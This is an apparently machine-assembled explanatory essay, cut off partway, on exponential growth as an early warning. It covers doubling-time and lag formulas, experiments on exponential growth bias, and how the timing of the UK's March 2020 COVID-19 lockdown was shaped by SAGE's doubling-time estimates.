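# Exponential trends as early warnings: which were acted on, which were ignored, and what this suggests for AI task horizons

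## What warning does exponential growth give?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Savings under compound interest, bacteria in fresh broth and case counts early in an epidemic all grow this way. If the growing quantity does serious harm above some level, the trend is also a warning. Anyone who knows how large the quantity is and how fast it doubles can estimate when it will reach that level, often while it is still too small to hurt anybody. Decision-makers have responded very differently to such warnings about a virus, industrial gases and carbon emissions, while chipmakers have used an exponential trend to plan their products.

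### Doubling times and straight lines

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978) gave a rule of thumb for estimating it, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. Something that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, and after three doublings, or about 42 years, it is eight times its original size. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 1% a year, a quantity takes about 70 years to double.

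If a quantity starts at x0 and has doubling time d, its size after time t is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is just the number of doublings so far. On an ordinary graph this curve lies almost flat along the bottom and then shoots up, which makes the early part nearly unreadable. A logarithmic scale fixes that by giving equal multiples equal space: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

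log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. If the line starts to bend downward, growth is slowing.

Epidemiologists estimate growth this way. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, fitted straight lines to the logarithm of confirmed cases across Europe in March 2020 and found doubling times between 2.2 and 4.3 days, averaging just under three. If testing misses a constant share of cases, the whole line sits lower but its slope stays the same. But if reporting rates fall over time, the data understate the growth. The estimate also depends heavily on which days are included in the fit when case numbers are small, which is when a warning would be most useful.

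### How much time is left

Call the danger level X. This is the value of the growing quantity at which people expect serious harm, and it may be known, guessed or absent. (A hospital can count its intensive care beds. Few other dangers come with a number so firm.) To find the time left, set x(t) equal to X, divide by x0 and take logarithms:

time left = d · log2(X/x0)

Suppose a quantity is at 1% of its danger level and doubles every month. It has to grow a hundredfold to reach that level, which takes log2(100), or about 6.6, months. It reaches 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64% in successive months, then passes the danger level during the seventh. For the first half of that time, it is below a tenth of the danger level.

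The formula is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the danger level. If the true danger level is twice as high as everybody thought, that adds only one month of warning. Pellis and colleagues made the same point about hospitals, noting that when cases double every three days, even the extreme effort of doubling capacity gains only three days. But the warning time is proportional to the doubling time, so if the quantity doubles every two weeks or so instead of every month, the 6.6 months shrink to 3.3.

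Sometimes the harm depends on the accumulated total instead of the current rate, as when people draw down a fixed stock or fill up a reservoir. Bartlett worked out this case for oil and coal. If consumption starts at r0 per year and grows at a fractional rate k, a stock of size R lasts for

(1/k) · ln(kR/r0 + 1)

years. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 36 if use grows by 5% a year. The same arithmetic applies to a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a long time after its release.

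### When action has to start

The time left is not the time available for deciding. Two delays eat into it. The detection lag is the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the data, and the response lag is the delay between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Call their sum L. During L the quantity goes on growing, and it multiplies by 2^(L/d). To keep it from passing X, decision-makers must therefore act when the figure in front of them stands at no more than

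X · 2^(−L/d)

In the example, suppose the data are up to date and a response takes three months to work. Three months are three doublings, so the response must begin when the quantity is at one eighth, or 12.5%, of its danger level. The quantity reaches that point in about 3.6 months. If the data are also a month old, L is four months and the decision must be made when the latest figure is 6.25%.

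What matters is the ratio of the lag to the doubling time:

| Total lag, in doubling times | Latest reading at which to act, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% |

With a lag of seven doublings, it is already too late to keep a quantity below its danger level when it reaches 1% of that level. A wrong doubling time also does the most harm when the lag spans many doublings. If the true doubling time in the example is half a month instead of a month, a three-month response has to start at 1.6% of the danger level, and the time left to decide falls from 3.6 months to about ten days.

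Pellis and colleagues found that the real epidemic had nearly the same ratio as the example. Restrictions took at least nine days, or three doubling times, to show up in the case counts, so cases could grow eightfold before anyone could see whether a measure had worked. They argued that growth rate and delay together are a better guide to timing than the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects, because that number doesn't include time.

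Planners can use the formula to set a trigger for action. In *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound*, Tran Kiem, Crépey and colleagues (2021) used a detailed model of France to calculate when a lockdown would have to start to keep COVID-19 patients from filling more than 62 intensive care beds per million people. If cases were doubling every ten days, it would have to start when 29 to 30 beds per million were filled. This is a little under half the limit, which corresponds to a lag of roughly one doubling time. Acting earlier also shortened the lockdown in the model, to 43 days for a limit of 40 beds per million compared with 59 days for a limit of 180.

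Growth often continues after an action takes effect, though the formula assumes it stops at once. People who catch a disease stay ill for weeks, so the number of patients keeps rising after new infections have begun to fall. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, estimated that active cases peaked at about 8 times their lockdown-day level in Italy and about 10 times in France. A sensible trigger would therefore have been about an eighth of what hospitals could handle in Italy, and a tenth in France. Casella suspected that politicians without training in modelling would struggle to grasp the size of this multiplier and might find out too late. X · 2^(−L/d) is best read as the latest defensible point to act, and acting somewhat earlier is prudent.

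### Why delay limits control

Any system that corrects itself by measuring its own results works with old information, and the older the information, the more gently it must correct to avoid overshooting. In a shower with long pipes, for example, someone who keeps turning the tap while the water is still cold ends up scalded. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) simulated an outbreak that began with 100 exposed people, under a rule that tightened or loosened restrictions as measured infections rose or fell. Replacing hospital data that were 14 days old with rapid tests that were 2 days old reduced cases by 80% and the restrictions needed by 6.7%. Better tuning of the rule cannot fully make up for the delay. Updating restrictions weekly or fortnightly worked about as well as updating them daily, but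 updating them every four weeks made cases swing up and down.

The models differ on how much delay is too much for controlling an epidemic. Casella concluded that fine steering of a growing epidemic, as opposed to crushing it with one strong measure, needs a total delay below about a quarter of the doubling time. The actual delays were around twice the doubling time, so by his analysis fine steering could not work. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also finds that control becomes unstable once the delay is too long compared with the time a person stays infectious. But van Heusden and colleagues controlled all 400 of their simulated epidemics with delays of 4 to 28 days. Their rule used the logarithm of measured infections, where exponential growth is a straight line and easier to correct, and they assumed that restrictions at full strength could always stop the spread.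 Casella had acknowledged that no theorem extends his limit to every possible policy. A long delay therefore probably does not make control impossible, but in all of these models it makes control much more burdensome.

The timing of restrictions matters even when their average level is fixed. In another simulation, van Heusden and colleagues compared schedules with the same average level of restrictions and the same number of infections at the end. Relaxing first and tightening later produced almost twice as many infections over the period as keeping restrictions constant, while tightening first and relaxing later produced 28% fewer.

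Since only the ratio L/d matters, either shortening the lag or slowing the growth gives more room to act. Donella Meadows, a systems theorist, argued in *Leverage Points* that slowing the growth is often more useful, because many delays are hard to change.

### What counts as heeding a warning

In *Early warning system*, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines the term to include monitoring and forecasting, as well as the communication and preparation that let people act before a hazard arrives. A correct forecast that changes nobody's behaviour falls short of this definition. Whether the harm occurred is too simple a measure of a warning's success. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary*, a study of strategic surprise, places the outcomes of warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and *Warning about War* likewise treats effective prevention as too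 narrow a measure of a warning's impact. Exponential trends add a complication, because a curve that flattens below the danger level may have done so because people acted, or it may have been about to flatten anyway.

It makes more sense to judge the decision. Here, a warning counts as heeded if people with the power to act changed course because of the trend while doing so could still prevent most of the harm. It counts as ignored if they had access to the trend but carried on as before without seriously weighing it. Much of what decision-makers do fits neither description.

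People may respond to an exponential trend late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* described February 2020 as "a lost month" and the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". Those governments did eventually act, and the second formula can measure how late such a response is. People may also expect the growth to continue and plan their work around it, without wanting to stop it. A company that designs a product for the computers it expects in three years takes exponential growth seriously, but it isn't responding to a danger.

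Reasonable waiting can look like neglect from the outside. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains when waiting is worthwhile, using the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, and clearing is irreversible. Waiting has value only if the government can learn more about the forest's worth in the meantime and so make a better-informed decision. With a growing danger, both the cost of the precaution and the harm itself may be irreversible. Waiting is then easiest to defend if useful information is likely to arrive before the quantity reaches X · 2^(−L/d). In the worked example, that point is 3.6 months away, so a study due in five months would not justify waiting.

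Acting too early also has drawbacks. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* reports that, in its model, overly cautious triggers made lockdowns considerably longer, while loose ones let patients exceed hospital capacity. Many growing quantities follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out almost exponential and flattens near a ceiling, so people who don't extrapolate are sometimes right. But people also tend to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line, which is called exponential growth bias and can make waiting feel safer than it is.

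Four cases show decision-makers in these different positions. In early 2020 governments faced COVID-19 outbreaks that could double every few days. Italy locked down at 7,375 confirmed cases and India at 434. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and the semiconductor industry came to plan its products and investments around a slower version of that trend, known as Moore's law. From the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then widely used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and governments agreed to restrict them while much of the science was still disputed. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by a few per cent a year for much of the twentieth century, and governments did little to restrain them for decades after scientists had projected the resulting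 warming.

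## Do people underestimate exponential growth, and can they be helped?

Most people underestimate exponential growth when they judge it without calculating, often by a large factor. Psychologists have found this since the 1970s in studies using number series, graphs, spreading pond weed and case counts from a real epidemic. Presenting the same information differently can remove much of the error. It is less clear how much the bias affects professionals who work with models, or whether it has ever delayed a government's decision.

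### The early experiments

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people short series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and asked them to estimate a later value. Often two thirds of the subjects gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value.

The errors followed a pattern. In the series above, each number is about e, or 2.72, times the one before. If the true multiplier at each step is e^b, people behaved as if it were

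α · e^(βb)

with α at or a little above 1 and β usually below 0.2. They used the same multiplier at every step, whether they worked through the years one at a time or jumped straight to the end. So they seemed to have the right kind of rule in mind, with far too little growth in it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person treats near-tripling as growth of about 22%. Five steps after 148 the series stands at about 22,000, and this person expects about 400.

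Someone who shrinks the exponent to a fifth of its true value also perceives the doubling time, and therefore the time left before a danger level, as five times as long. In the earlier example of a quantity at 1% of its danger level, they would expect to have nearly three years left instead of 6.6 months.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. It tested 128 psychology students in Leiden. Some saw only three numbers from a series (3, 20, 148), while others saw five or seven numbers covering the same range. For the series from 3 to 148, the curves fitted to the answers imply a typical estimate of about 780 from three numbers and 320 from seven, when the correct answer was about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers favoured the explanation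 that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller as more numbers fill the gap. The students who saw only three numbers weren't really more sensitive to the rate of growth, just more willing to name a big number.

The same two psychologists then replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading across a pond, which should be easier to picture. People still underestimated the growth, and again they did worse when they saw the pond more often. This suggests that daily updates may not make a trend obvious, because each change looks smaller when updates are more frequent.

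Inverting the series, so that population growth appears as a shrinking amount of land per person, worked better. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people judged falling series considerably better than rising ones, both as numbers and as graphs. People seem to look at the start of a series, which is where a falling series has its largest differences.

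Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that a seminal and increasingly cited early study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed. But later researchers using other tasks and other participants also found that people underestimate exponential growth, so the finding doesn't depend on any one early experiment.

### Guessing the course of a real epidemic

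*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans recruited through MTurk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The studies took place in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days.

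In study 1, participants guessed how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average guesses lay almost on a straight line. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, even though they gave higher figures for the early days. People can badly misjudge growth without thinking the problem is small today.

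Study 2 tested a short correction. Before guessing the past week's figures, half of the participants read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upward more than the control group's but still fell short of the real figures. They also supported social distancing more than the control group did.

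Participants in study 3 learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. One group answered in a single step. The other first estimated the number for four dates along the way, each three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher. This group was also more in favour of distancing and a lockdown. The increases in support in studies 2 and 3 were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (P = 0.019 and P = 0.024), and Lammers and colleagues did not report how large they were.

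Earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues thought these small interventions worked because the epidemic mattered so much to people that they were more ready to learn. A simpler possibility is that the experimenters in studies 2 and 3 supplied the growth factor. Anyone who knows that cases double every three days and has to write down a figure for every third day only needs to keep doubling. In the older experiments, people had to work out the growth factor themselves, which they are bad at, and going year by year made no difference.

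A German replication gives a better idea of the effect on opinions. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated study 3 in November 2020 with 124 politics students. They expected less bias from this group because most had recently finished school mathematics and had been hearing about exponential growth in the news for months. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the total for 9 April. Those who were told to double the number every three days, with space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher on average than the control group's. They also rated limits on personal contacts about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their support for closing restaurants, requiring masks and moving some teaching online did not differ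 significantly.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also reexamined the American data and suspected that 10 to 15% of the participants had answered carelessly. Random answers in this task tend to be too high, so the 173% figure is probably less exact than it looks. They acknowledged that their own treatment may have helped partly by hinting that the growth was exponential.

Another problem is that these experiments measure only whether people can follow a rule of constant growth. Judging whether growth will stay constant is a separate and often harder problem. Five more doublings after 25 March would have brought the American total to 1.6 million by 9 April, but growth slowed, and the confirmed count on that day was under half a million. A student who guessed 500,000 would have shown exponential growth bias and still made an accurate forecast.

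### Growth rates, doubling times and days gained

Experts usually have some choice in how they describe a trend. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested several descriptions on 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, when the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. The study excluded students of science and mathematics, and many of the participants were studying law or medicine. All were asked to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

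The students read about a country with 974 infections. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. They also considered precautions that would cut the growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
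| Cases after 30 days of fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days of slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained before cases reach 1 million | about 50 | 60 | 50 |

If cases grew each day by 26% of the starting number, there would be fewer than 9,000 after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that linear figure than to a million. Giving students doubling times helped a great deal, but two thirds of those students still guessed too low.

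The third row matters most for policy because governments can often slow growth but can seldom stop it, and the students misjudged the benefit of slowing growth even more than the growth itself. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the experiment, compared each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between that student's own two forecasts, which should be the same number. Among students who were asked about precautions first, the estimated benefit was only around 37% of that difference when growth was presented as a rate, and 14% when it was presented as a doubling time. So people who underestimate an epidemic will tend to undervalue the measures against it by even more.

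Knowing about the bias did little to protect students from it. Of those who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times believed that most other participants had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which still looks wrong after the viewer has learned how it works. They advise people to distrust their intuition and calculate, for example by converting growth rates into doubling times with Bartlett's rule (they divide 72, instead of 70, by the percentage growth rate).

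Asking about time instead of cases nearly solved the problem. Getting from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings. That takes 30 days if cases double every three days, and 80 days if precautions slow the doubling to every eight days, so the precautions gain 50 days. Once somebody has counted the doublings, the calculation needs only multiplication and subtraction. The median student given doubling times got the answer exactly right.

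Part of the improvement comes from the change of scale, since misjudging the number of cases by a factor of two is equivalent to misjudging the time by only three days. But the share of students who undervalued the precautions also fell, from 87% to 36% among those given doubling times. An official who wants the public to understand a restriction would therefore do better to say how many days it gains than how many infections it prevents. The same applies to advisers who brief ministers, although the experiment did not include any ministers.

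### Linear and logarithmic charts

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to where the next value would fall or by naming a number. People extended linear trends accurately and with almost no bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy. They made this error even when pointing, which suggests that it comes partly from how people see the curve and not only from a reluctance to name large numbers. A logarithmic axis reduced the error.

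Many readers, however, can't interpret logarithmic charts. In 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. More than four fifths of those with the linear chart correctly answered a basic question about it, compared with fewer than half of those with the logarithmic one. A logarithmic scale also makes a very large number look only slightly higher than a large one, so a reader can see that growth is steady but miss how much harm it implies. For the general public, a linear chart with the doubling time written next to it is probably the safer choice. A logarithmic chart is better for people who have to extrapolate and know how to read one.

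### Do professionals make the same mistake?

Education doesn't seem to remove the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research that found the bias in people with more mathematical training or relevant experience, and in experiments that paid participants for correct answers. That research also suggests that people who understand exponential growth least are especially confident in their forecasts. The Swiss law and medical students are also the kind of people who later run hospitals and ministries.

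But professionals seldom have to guess. An epidemiologist calculates the doubling time from case counts. A biased sense of growth could still affect which assumptions professionals put into a model and whether they believe its output. Experiments in which students guess numbers cannot measure this effect.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is a well-known example of professionals underestimating exponential growth. In 2010, when the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar panels, the central scenario in the IEA's annual outlook had capacity reaching about 180 gigawatts in 2024. Capacity reached that level in a little over four years, and by the end of 2024 it was more than ten times the scenario's figure.

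The agency raised its figures in later editions, but for years they were still too low. Successive editions showed annual installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. If the same amount of capacity is installed every year, total capacity grows in a straight line, so the scenarios had the shape that exponential growth bias would produce.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central one worked out what would follow from policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and left out any support for solar power they might add later. That is a fair description of the method, so the gap is not simply a forecasting error. It is a weaker defence of the repeated misses, because many readers took the central scenario as the agency's best guess, and after several large errors in the same direction, its assumptions about costs and construction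 deserved more suspicion. Still, the mistake came from a detailed model with cautious inputs, and it can be explained without assuming that anyone at the agency had trouble understanding exponential growth. Teaching its analysts about doubling times would probably not have fixed it.

### From misjudging growth to delaying action

There is still little research on epidemics. By February 2022, Berg, Lungu and colleagues had found only about a dozen eligible studies for the systematic review they planned in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022). They decided not to combine the results statistically because the studies' methods and measures differed too much.

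Most participants in these experiments were students or lay people answering online. The researchers measured estimates and opinions, so we don't know whether a person who moves 0.8 points towards approving contact limits would stay at home. It's also unclear how long the effect of a three-sentence reminder lasts, since participants gave their opinions in the same session in which they read it.

It is harder still to show that the bias affected government decisions. Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump's focus on low case numbers early in the epidemic as a striking example of the bias, and some British officials later said that colleagues in government had not grasped exponential growth. Both are consistent with the experiments, but neither shows that the bias caused a delay. A leader who emphasizes today's low numbers may misunderstand exponential growth, or may understand it well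 and prefer not to alarm people. A cabinet with an accurate projection might also wait because it doubts the data or thinks a lockdown would do too much harm. Blaming the bias for a particular delay would require evidence of what the decision-makers expected to happen and what they would have done had they expected something worse.

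## Why did some governments act on early COVID-19 growth while others waited?

Britain's delay is useful to study because a public inquiry has collected the advice that ministers received in early 2020 and questioned the people who gave it. The government's scientists calculated the epidemic's growth, but until about 20 March they used a doubling time nearly twice as long as the real one. That mistake explains some of the delay in March, but not the delay in February or the same government's late response in the autumn. Taiwan and South Korea started acting in January, when they had too few cases to calculate a doubling time.

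### Britain from January to 23 March 2020

Neil Ferguson's team of epidemic modellers at Imperial College London began work on the virus on 13 January 2020, within two weeks of the first international reports, according to *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). Five people produced the team's first analysis of the outbreak in Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 staff and students were contributing. Their results went to a committee of modellers known as SPI-M-O, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired SAGE and briefed ministers. Ferguson had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic.

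China closed off Hubei, the province around Wuhan, on 23 and 24 January. Britain confirmed its first cases on 31 January, but its four governments did little to prepare in February. They knew that in their "reasonable worst case" up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and very many would die. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was inadequate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticises the governments for not improving that system, because its inadequacy made a lockdown more likely.

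On 2 March 2020, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* warned that the virus was probably already spreading from person to person within the UK. England recorded its first death on 5 March. Italy locked down on 9 March. That day, Whitty told a press conference that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early.

On 12 March the government asked anyone with a new cough or fever to stay at home, and stopped testing them unless they went into hospital. A typical patient went into hospital about five days after falling ill, so this added several days to the detection lag just as cases were growing fastest.

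Ministers went further on 16 March, advising everybody to avoid unnecessary contact and telling whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. They announced school closures on 18 March, shut pubs and restaurants on 20 March and, on the evening of 23 March, ordered people to stay at home.

### Three days or five

For most of this period SAGE believed that cases were doubling every five to six days. On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues presented the modelling committee with their estimate for Europe of about three days. They also showed that Britain was two weeks behind Italy, whereas SAGE had thought it was two to four weeks behind. A team from Public Health England brought its own three-day estimate to the same meeting.

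The longer figure came mainly from early, limited data from Wuhan. A few researchers had found shorter doubling times in Chinese data as early as January, but no journal had yet reviewed their papers. Meanwhile, the best-known research groups and journals were publishing figures of five to seven days, which other scientists then cited. When Pellis and colleagues submitted their own estimate, the journal took a month to reject it as not novel enough, invited a revised version, and then rejected that as outdated.

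Focusing on the reproduction number made the error harder to spot. A value of 2.2 is consistent with an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days, but also with one that doubles about every 3.5 days if people pass the virus on sooner after catching it. So a committee could have the reproduction number roughly right and still expect the wave far too late.

The choice between three days and five matters more than it seems to, because officials never see today's infections. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SAGE, put the delay from infection to a reported test result at 12 days. The climate scientist James Annan used that delay in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) to compare two epidemics that look identical in the latest figures, each with 100 reported cases. If cases double every three days, the 12 days contain four doublings, and if they double every five days, only 2.4:

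100 · 2^(12/3) = 1,600

100 · 2^(12/5) ≈ 530

Counting infections that tests never detect would raise both results by the same proportion. The slower epidemic needs another eight days to reach 1,600 infections, so anyone who had planned on a doubling time of five days and then accepted three lost eight days of preparation.

| | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Infections now, for 100 reported cases | 1,600 | about 530 |
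| Peak without control | about a month sooner, and nearly twice as high | in the summer |
| Reproduction number in Annan's example | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Contacts must fall to | 30% of normal | 40% of normal |

The last row poses the hardest problem for a planner. An epidemic shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the reproduction number starts at 2.4, cutting contacts to 40% of normal lowers it to 0.96, just enough for the epidemic to shrink. If it starts at 3.2, the same cut lowers it only to 1.28, and the epidemic keeps growing. Measures that would have controlled the epidemic SAGE assumed might therefore have failed against the real one, even if ministers had introduced them on time.

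*Protecting London* is a paper that Whitty sent to the Prime Minister on 18 March. According to a list of evidence from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), it reported that London had 800 intensive care beds, that COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, and that Whitty expected the beds to run out in 15 days. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, so his estimate assumes that the number doubled every five days. If it doubled every three days, the beds would run out in nine. New restrictions took at least nine days to affect case counts, so in that case even a lockdown that afternoon would have had no visible effect until the last beds were filling.

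Whitty also told the Prime Minister that SAGE would better understand the effect of the existing measures in two to three weeks. That was too late to be useful, because even at the slower growth rate the paper assumed, the beds would run out by about then.

*UK predictions for SAGE*, a modelling paper from around the time schools closed, used a doubling time of under three days and projected that the health service would be overwhelmed in seven to eight days. According to the paper, Italy, with all its measures in place, had so far only slowed growth to a doubling time of between five and a half and six days, about the same figure Imperial had been using for a Britain that took no measures.

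### When the advisers changed their minds

Vallance told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that SAGE changed its advice because modellers saw in mid-March that the epidemic was doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. He said SAGE then advised introducing the remaining measures as soon as possible. He later told the Inquiry that SAGE had pressed for urgent action from 16 March, which would make ministers responsible for the final week of delay.

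Annan disputes this. SAGE's minutes for 16 March record advice to bring in more social distancing as soon as possible, but they also give a doubling time of five to six days. Whitty was still using that figure two days later. Pellis and colleagues recall SAGE revising it after the meeting on 20 March. The minutes for 23 March give a shorter doubling time, three to four days, for intensive care patients.

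Vallance seems to be right that SAGE became more urgent on 16 March, but wrong about why. Some of the modellers may well have suspected faster growth before then, since a simple plot of confirmed cases was enough to show it. But the government's formal advice still contained the old growth estimate.

Whether ministers or scientists were more to blame for the delay depends on when ministers learned of the three-day doubling time. If they had the figure by 16 March, they spent a week on half-measures while cases roughly quintupled. If it reached them around 20 March, they closed the pubs that day and locked down within three more days, which is quick for a government. The documents support the later date, so most of the error in timing came from the scientists, although ministers were still slow in the final week given what SAGE told them on 16 March.

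### What a week would have changed

The argument over the delay began in June 2020, when Edmunds said that waiting had probably led to many deaths (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*). Matt Hancock, the health secretary, insisted the government had taken the right decisions at the right time. Three days later, Ferguson said that locking down a week earlier could have halved the number of deaths.

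More than five years later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached almost the same figure. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) includes its estimate that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. The Inquiry rejected the argument that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. It concluded that by then they had no choice, but only because they had acted so slowly. If they had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

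The 23,000 figure comes from Ferguson's colleagues at Imperial, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021). They built a model that tracks people of different ages through infection, illness, hospital and recovery or death, with care homes as a separate group. They fitted it to each of England's seven health service regions, using data on deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibodies in blood donors, then changed the lockdown date and reran it.

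| Start of lockdown | Modelled deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A simple doubling calculation gives a much larger benefit than the model's 48%. If an epidemic doubles every three days, it grows about fivefold in a week, so locking down a week sooner should have prevented about 80% of the deaths. The model's figure corresponds to a doubling time of seven or eight days.

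Most of the gap probably comes from the measures that preceded the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues fitted three growth rates to England's confirmed cases: 21% a day at first, about 6% a day once the mid-March distancing advice took effect, and -4% a day under lockdown. Over a week, cases multiply by 3.8 at the first rate but by only 1.5 at the second. Starting only the lockdown a week earlier replaces a week of slow growth. When Arnold and colleagues also moved the distancing advice a week earlier, they removed a week of fast growth, and modelled cases fell by 74%. They estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69.

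Care homes probably reduce the benefit further. They accounted for 28% of deaths by August in the Imperial model, and infections there kept rising after the lockdown cut transmission everywhere else.

The figure has attracted a lot of criticism. Two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They have a point about the wording, since Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and their interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer. An earlier version of their analysis, which the Science Media Centre put to outside experts, estimated 21,000 fewer deaths out of 36,700, or 57%. The later version gives a similar number of lives saved but a percentage about ten points lower.

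An article in UnHerd (2025) objects more broadly, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average and a study in which countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence because governments with the worst outbreaks had the strongest reasons to lock down, which can hide the benefit. An average over many countries is also a poor guide to the effect of a lockdown in a particular week in a country where cases were doubling every three days. Still, the article raises a fair question about how much a legal order adds when people are already staying at home.

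Some statisticians conclude from English data that infections had probably started to fall before the full lockdown, and that milder measures did more than the Imperial model implies. If they are right, 23,000 overstates what an earlier stay-at-home order would have achieved. But if the advice of 16 March was enough to turn the epidemic around, giving it a week earlier would still have saved a great many lives, with much less disruption than a lockdown.

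The estimate covers only the first wave. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic, which killed 227,000 people in the UK by 2023. Knock and colleagues noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

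### Why Britain waited

The wrong doubling time, combined with a belief that restrictions could come too soon, probably delayed the response by about a week. According to the Inquiry, advisers initially recommended holding measures back until the epidemic was nearer its peak, partly so that immunity would build up in the population. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's chief adviser, has said that experts "advised us to do almost nothing". He has his own reputation to defend and accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history, but his account is close to the Inquiry's on this point.

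The advisers had some reason to wait. If a country can keep up restrictions for only a few months, they do the most good when infections are highest, and suppressing the virus early may only delay the wave. But acting just before the peak requires knowing when it will come, and SAGE expected it in the summer. This strategy depends heavily on the doubling time, and SAGE's estimate was badly wrong when it adopted the strategy. If Arnold and colleagues are right that acting a week sooner would have halved the time in lockdown, the worry about fatigue was a reason to act sooner rather than wait.

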